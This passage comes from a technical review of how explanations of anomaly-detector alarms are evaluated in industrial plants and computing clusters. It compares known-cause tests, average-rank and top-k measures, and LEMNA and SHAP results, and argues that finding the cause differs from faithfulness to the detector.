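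5. Record signed changes after single deletions as well as cumulative ones, and run the insertion test too. Single deletions miss inputs that can stand in for each other, and cumulative curves hide the effect of each reading.
6. Compare the ranking with random stretches of the same length, with "newest first" and with the channel errors. Beating only a random order shows very little.
7. Randomise the forecaster's weights and check that the explanations change. Then plant an effect of known size and check that the attributions recover its sign and size.
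8. Run the test on real alarms, false alarms and normal windows separately, and report how many individual explanations did worse than the controls as well as the average.

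## Tests against known causes

Researchers most often evaluate explanations of alarms by taking a dataset in which someone manipulated or broke known channels and checking how high the explanation ranks those channels. The test takes little effort because several public datasets record which channels were affected and the detector does not need to run again. It also addresses the question an operator is most likely to ask, namely which channels are at fault.

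### Top-k recall and average rank

Suppose a plant has $C$ channels and the manipulated one comes at position $r_m$ in the explanation of attack $m$. Over $M$ attacks, the usual measures are

$$\text{top-}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[r_m \le k] \qquad\qquad \text{AvgRank} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{r_m}{C}$$

Top-k recall is the share of attacks in which the manipulated channel ranks among the first $k$. Average rank, which Fung and colleagues proposed, is the channel's mean position as a fraction of the number of channels, so results from plants of different sizes can be averaged together. A lower average rank is better, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

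The two measures can favour different explanations. With 51 channels and three attacks, an explanation that ranks the true cause 1st, 1st and 28th has an average rank of 0.196, and so does one that ranks it 10th every time. The first identifies the cause in two attacks but is nearly useless in the third, while the second never ranks the cause first but always places it in the top ten.

Studies also differ in how they count attacks on several channels. If an attacker manipulates three channels and the three top-ranked channels include only one of them, the recall that Mishra and colleagues use is 1/3, while a measure that accepts any true cause gives 1. Fung and colleagues count each manipulated channel as a separate case. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare even on the same dataset. Scores also depend on $k$. On the ten-channel dataset that Mishra and colleagues used,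 every method had perfect top-10 recall.

### Five detectors and 156 manipulations

Earlier studies reported that the channels with the largest errors usually reveal an attack, but one was based on ten attacks and another on only two. Fung and colleagues tested this on 156 manipulations: 43 in SWaT, 24 in WADI (a water-distribution testbed) and 89 in a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. In the simulator, they shifted one sensor or actuator at a time by two, three or five standard deviations and let the rest of the plant react.

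The study used five detectors. A linear autoregressive model forecasts each channel from its own past, and PASAD measures how far each channel has departed from a compressed description of its normal behavior. The other three are neural forecasters that combine information across channels: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM). The table shows how well ranking the channels by error (for PASAD, by distance from normal) identified the manipulated channel at the moment of the alarm.

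| Detector | Manipulations detected | Cause ranked first | Cause in top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

Fung and colleagues suggest that the first two detectors do worst because they treat each channel separately, so a channel that merely reacts to an attack looks as abnormal as the manipulated one. Comparisons between rows need care because each detector is scored only on the manipulations it detected. The GRU has the best average rank, but it missed many manipulations that the CNN caught, and these may have been the hard ones.

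The study then compared channel errors with LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps, three saliency-map variants, and a method that replaces one channel at a time with its normal average. In the earlier artificial cases, where a single shifted channel was the only source of error, saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA had done best and had mostly beaten channel errors. On the 156 manipulations, with explanations computed at the moment of the alarm, all three did worse than channel errors for every neural detector. For the CNN, their average ranks were 0.257, 0.224 and 0.246, compared with 0.187 for channel errors.

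### Why the moment of explanation matters

This is partly because the window contains only the 50 readings before the one that triggers the alarm. If the alarm sounds at the first manipulated reading, those 50 are all normal, so an attribution over them cannot reflect the manipulation, whereas the channel error already includes the newest reading. The next table groups the CNN's detections by the time from the start of the attack to the alarm and gives average ranks.

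| Steps until alarm | Manipulations | Channel error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

LEMNA's 0.388 for early alarms is not far from random. For late alarms, Fung and colleagues argue that the plant's reactions to the attack obscure its origin. This fits the results for the saliency map and SHAP, but channel errors and LEMNA did best on the latest alarms. Over all three networks, the middle group had the best score in 8 of 12 comparisons. That group is small, with 9 to 12 manipulations per network, and the groups contain different attacks, so they may differ in more than timing.

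A cleaner comparison uses the same attacks but starts the window exactly when the anomaly begins. LEMNA's average rank then improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM, making it the best single method for all three networks. Channel errors barely changed, and got slightly worse for two of the networks.

Operators don't know when an attack began, so they can't place the window this way, but they may get much of the gain by waiting. For alarms that came at least 50 steps into an attack, LEMNA scored between 0.101 and 0.116 with the ordinary window, which ends at the alarm. An engineer who recomputes the explanation one window length after an early alarm would have similar data if the attack were still going on.

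### On-off valves and combined rankings

The type of channel matters as much as the timing. With the window at the start of the anomaly, the CNN's channel errors gave an average rank of 0.162 for manipulated sensors, 0.306 for actuators with continuous settings and 0.330 for on-off actuators such as valves. LEMNA's average ranks were 0.085, 0.034 and 0.291. Fung and colleagues think attribution methods do badly on valves because the methods treat "open" and "closed" as points on a continuous scale. LEMNA, for instance, perturbs the input to fit its local model, which can produce valve positions that don't exist. Small manipulations were also harder to trace than large ones for every method.

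Since the methods fail on different attacks, the researchers combined them. Each channel's score is a sum of its normalised channel error, saliency and LEMNA value, with extra weight $\beta$ on the last two if the channel is an actuator:

$$s = \begin{cases} s_{\text{error}} + s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}} & \text{for a sensor}\\ s_{\text{error}} + \beta\, s_{\text{saliency}} + \beta\, s_{\text{LEMNA}} & \text{for an actuator}\end{cases}$$

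The combination beat each of its parts at most time steps. It worked best with $\beta = 2.5$ and an explanation computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers found these settings on the same attacks they used for scoring, so the advantage on new attacks may be smaller.

The formula also favours actuators. With $\beta = 2.5$, a sensor with three values of 0.1 scores 0.3, while an actuator with the same values scores 0.6. This may well help to find manipulated actuators, but it is based on experience with attacks, not on anything the forecaster computes. The sum also combines an exact share of the anomaly score, a gradient of that score and an attribution of one channel's forecast, so it does not describe any single output of the detector. The study's most accurate ranking therefore cannot be called faithful in a precise sense.

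### How accurate a list has to be

To find out whether imperfect rankings are useful, Fung and colleagues surveyed the seven practitioners mentioned at the start, recruited by email and LinkedIn. All had worked with rule-based detectors, and four had also worked with machine-learning ones. The practitioners saw a sample output for an attack on SWaT and rated hypothetical versions of it from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). The error rate, in brackets, is the share of attacks in which the list omits the manipulated channel.

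| Channels shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 channels, which can't omit the cause, scored only 2.43. The practitioners evidently want the list to narrow the search without many omissions. One preferred at most ten sensors with few errors, depending on how much testing it would take to find the cause.

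The high error rates roughly match a ranking by channel error for the LSTM on SWaT, and the medium ones match the combined ranking. At the methods' current accuracy, the ratings therefore range from about 1.3 to 3.1. The exact ratings deserve little weight because the sample was small and each question showed three error rates side by side, which encourages respondents to rate them relative to one another. For example, a 10% error rate scored 4.14 for five channels, where it was the lowest of the three, but 3.14 for twenty channels, where it was the middle one.

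### Causes that leave no large deviation

Later work explains why rankings by deviation miss so many causes. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, split the task in two. A method first has to get the true cause onto a shortlist of $K$ candidates (retrieval) and then has to rank it near the top of that list (reranking). The overall score is the product:

$$\text{top-}k = \text{Retrieval@}K \times \text{Rerank@}k$$

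One study ranked channels by how far each had risen above its normal level, without using a forecaster. The top 15 channels included the cause in 64% of faults on WADI, 53% on SWaT and 35% on data from building heating and ventilation systems. In 43 of the 53 misses, the causal channel had switched state, dropped or stayed the same rather than risen, and the fault was visible only through its effects on other channels. Squared forecast error would increase for a drop as well as a rise, so ranking by it should miss fewer of these causes, but it would still miss a channel whose readings look normal.

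On three benchmarks of online-shop and ticketing software, the same shortlist contained the cause in 98% to 100% of cases. The faults in these benchmarks, such as an overloaded processor, raise the faulty service's own measurements, so a method may do well on them just by finding the largest rise.

Stanzione and colleagues offer a harder benchmark, SHAD. It contains 215 series from a distributed storage system, each with 171 channels recorded once a minute for 18 hours. Nothing goes wrong in 83 of the series. In the others, the researchers disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network or killed storage processes, and labelled the channels of the component they targeted.

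One study tested 18 detectors and examined the channel scores of three strong ones: a forecasting CNN; OmniAnomaly, which reconstructs its input; and KMeansAD, which measures the distance to clusters of typical patterns. It evaluated the scores with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives labelled channels more credit the higher they rank and equals 1 when they all come first.

| Fault | Labelled channels | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random ranking |
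|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| One server's storage processes | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Storage processes on several servers | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The detectors did little better than chance and often did worse. The higher scores in the last row mean little because more than half of all channels count as correct there, so a random ranking does just as well.

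The labels explain some of this. They leave out channels that a fault disturbs indirectly, and they can also be too broad. Each server has 47 channels, 28 of them for its disks. When one storage process crashes, every channel on that server seems to count as a cause, including those of disks that the crash may not have affected. Stanzione and colleagues tested only the detectors' own scores. It is unknown whether SHAP or LEMNA would do better on SHAD.

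Five language models did worse still, succeeding in only 1% to 2% of cases when asked to name at least one affected channel. They received each series as summary statistics, as an image with one panel per channel, or as a written description of that image. Telling them that an anomaly was present raised their success rate by about 7 percentage points. A channel picked at random would be a labelled one in about 27% of single-server failures, so the wording of the task or the scoring of the answers probably contributed to the low results.

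### Exathlon, an earlier benchmark without channel labels

SHAD's main advance on the older *Exathlon* benchmark is that it labels individual channels. For *Exathlon*, Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) recorded 2,283 measurements a second from a computing cluster and caused 97 anomalies of six types, such as bursts of input and failed processes. Their labels give the period of each disturbance and the period of its after-effects, but not the channels involved, so they can't be used to compute top-k recall.

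They scored explanations on three other properties. Conciseness is the number of channels an explanation uses. Consistency measures whether explanations of similar data use the same channels, through the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is channel $j$'s share of all mentions. It is 0 if every explanation names the same single channel. Accuracy applies the explanation as a rule to further data and checks whether it separates anomalous from normal readings.

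With the data reduced to 19 features, LIME used about four features per explanation, but those features changed between slightly different samples of the same anomaly. Their entropy across samples was 3.34, equivalent to about ten features appearing equally often. EXstream and MacroBase, which compare the anomalous stretch with the normal data just before it, had entropies of 1.66 and 1.80. They took seconds at most per explanation, while LIME took about four minutes.

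But these two methods never run the detector, so their better scores can't reflect greater faithfulness. A rule that always named the same channel would have perfect consistency. The accuracy measure comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but Jacob and colleagues check the rules against the true labels. Checking them against the detector's own alarms would have measured how well an explanation reproduces the detector's decisions.

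### Why finding the cause is not evidence of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean a relation between an explanation and a model. A list of manipulated channels, however, describes the plant, and it would be the same if the plant had a different detector or none.

Some papers use the term "root cause" for the channels that contribute most to the anomaly score, whether or not those channels caused the anomaly. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) calls each channel's combined forecast and reconstruction error its "root cause score", averages these into the anomaly score, and reports the channels with the highest values as root causes.

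The results of Fung and colleagues show that an explanation can be faithful to the detector and still miss the cause of an anomaly. Ranking channels by error accounts exactly for the anomaly score of their neural forecasters, but it put the manipulated channel first in only 24% to 39% of detected cases. In the rest, other channels had larger errors, often presumably because the plant was reacting to the attack. In those cases, an explanation that named the manipulated channel as the largest contributor would have scored better on the test but misreported the calculation.

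Conversely, a ranking can find the cause whether or not the detector reacts to it. With the window at the start of the anomaly, the researchers also computed explanations for attacks that the detector had missed:

| Detector | LEMNA, detected | LEMNA, missed | Channel error, detected | Channel error, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| GRU | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.146 | 0.352 |
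| LSTM | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.379 |

For the CNN and the LSTM, LEMNA did about equally well in detected and missed cases. That is useful to an operator searching old records, but the missed cases had no alarm to explain, so whatever LEMNA picked up was not what separates an alarm from no alarm. LEMNA may still be faithful to the forecasting model, because it explains the forecast of the channel with the largest error, and that forecast may depend on the manipulated readings even when the total error stays below the threshold. The test can't show whether LEMNA is faithful. Channel errors did much worse when the score was low, as a description of the score should.

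Similar scores across detectors, such as those Mishra and colleagues reported, are ambiguous for the same reason. So is LEMNA's average rank, which was close to 0.1 for all three networks. The detectors may have learned the same relations between channels, in which case faithful explanations would agree. Or the rankings may mostly reflect which readings are unusual, which can be determined without a detector. Running the same method on a network with randomised weights would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither study reports doing so.

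Methods that ignore the detector can do well. Muhammad and colleagues gave a language model a few statistics for each shortlisted channel and asked it to pick the cause. It was right in 33% of faults on WADI, compared with 21% for the best conventional method. On the heating and ventilation data, adding a short description of the system raised the model's accuracy from 15% to 28%, although a similar description lowered it on SWaT. The description has no information about how a forecaster works, so the higher accuracy can't reflect greater faithfulness.

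Finally, a trained model may not use the inputs that its designers consider relevant. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that classified an artificial dataset with 100% accuracy but used only some of the features meant to determine the answer. An explanation that correctly left out the unused features would score lower if it were compared with the full set of intended features.

### The case for scoring causes anyway

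A fair defence of tests against known causes is that operators have to repair a plant, not understand a neural network. Fung and colleagues set out to find the manipulated channel and measured success at finding it. Among lists of the same length, the practitioners they surveyed gave higher ratings to those that omitted that channel less often.

But if only the cause matters, as this defence holds, there is no reason to favour explanations of the detector over other ways of finding the cause. A study should therefore compare them with methods that use only the data, with plant diagrams and with the judgement of experienced staff. If querying the forecaster does not make the list more accurate, the engineers can leave that step out.

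Known-cause tests also leave out false alarms. Fung and colleagues scored only attacks, although three of the seven practitioners complained about false alarms. A method could have perfect top-1 recall and still attribute the alarm to a healthy valve, with equal confidence, every time the forecaster mispredicted a normal change of operation.

### A test that scores both

A combined test needs cases in which the cause of the fault differs from what triggered the alarm, so that an explanation can match one without matching the other. *AttributionLab* recommends designing the data and the network together, so that the features the network uses are known. Two forecasters make this possible for the tank. Forecaster A computes 0.8 × level + 0.5 × inflow, and forecaster B computes 0.4 × temperature + 0.5 × inflow. Before each fault, the level is 10, the inflow is 4 and the temperature is 20, so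 both predict 10. The alarm threshold is again a squared error of 9.

| Fault | Forecaster | Forecast, observed level | Known cause | What a faithful explanation reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter jumps to 16 | A | 16, 10 | Inflow meter | The inflow reading raised the forecast |
| Temperature sensor jumps to 35 | B | 16, 10 | Temperature sensor | The temperature reading raised the forecast |
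| Temperature sensor jumps to 35 | A | 10, 10 | Temperature sensor | No alarm, and no use of temperature |
| Unmonitored valve lets in water | A | 10, 16 | Valve | The observed level is above the forecast |

A method that only looks for unusual readings identifies the right cause in the first three rows. In the third row, however, that cause is the temperature, which forecaster A does not use, so the explanation is unfaithful to the forecaster. In the last row, a faithful explanation must fail the known-cause test because the cause is the valve, which is not among the detector's inputs.

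With real forecasters, the researchers would have to measure the last column by intervention. They could restore each faulty or disturbed reading to its value from a run without the fault, recompute the anomaly score, and compare the changes with those predicted from the explanation. This is possible with a simulator such as the one for the Tennessee Eastman process, which can run the same operation with and without a fault. They could then train several forecasters, withholding different channels from each, to vary the information available to the detector while keeping the fault the same.

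The artificial cases of Fung and colleagues came close to this, because the known cause was also the only source of the model's error. But the researchers shifted each channel in turn and always expected the shifted channel to rank first. If a forecaster ignores a channel, shifting that channel creates no error, and a faithful explanation gives it a score of zero. A combined test should leave such cases out of the average or count a score of zero as correct.

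Another variation, which Stanzione and colleagues suggest for detection research, is to remove the directly affected channels from the data and test whether detectors still flag the fault. Any remaining alarm must come from side effects, so an explanation that identifies them should score higher for faithfulness, even though its top-k recall is zero by construction. The two scores belong in separate columns because averaging them would reward a method for guessing the cause while misdescribing the alarm.
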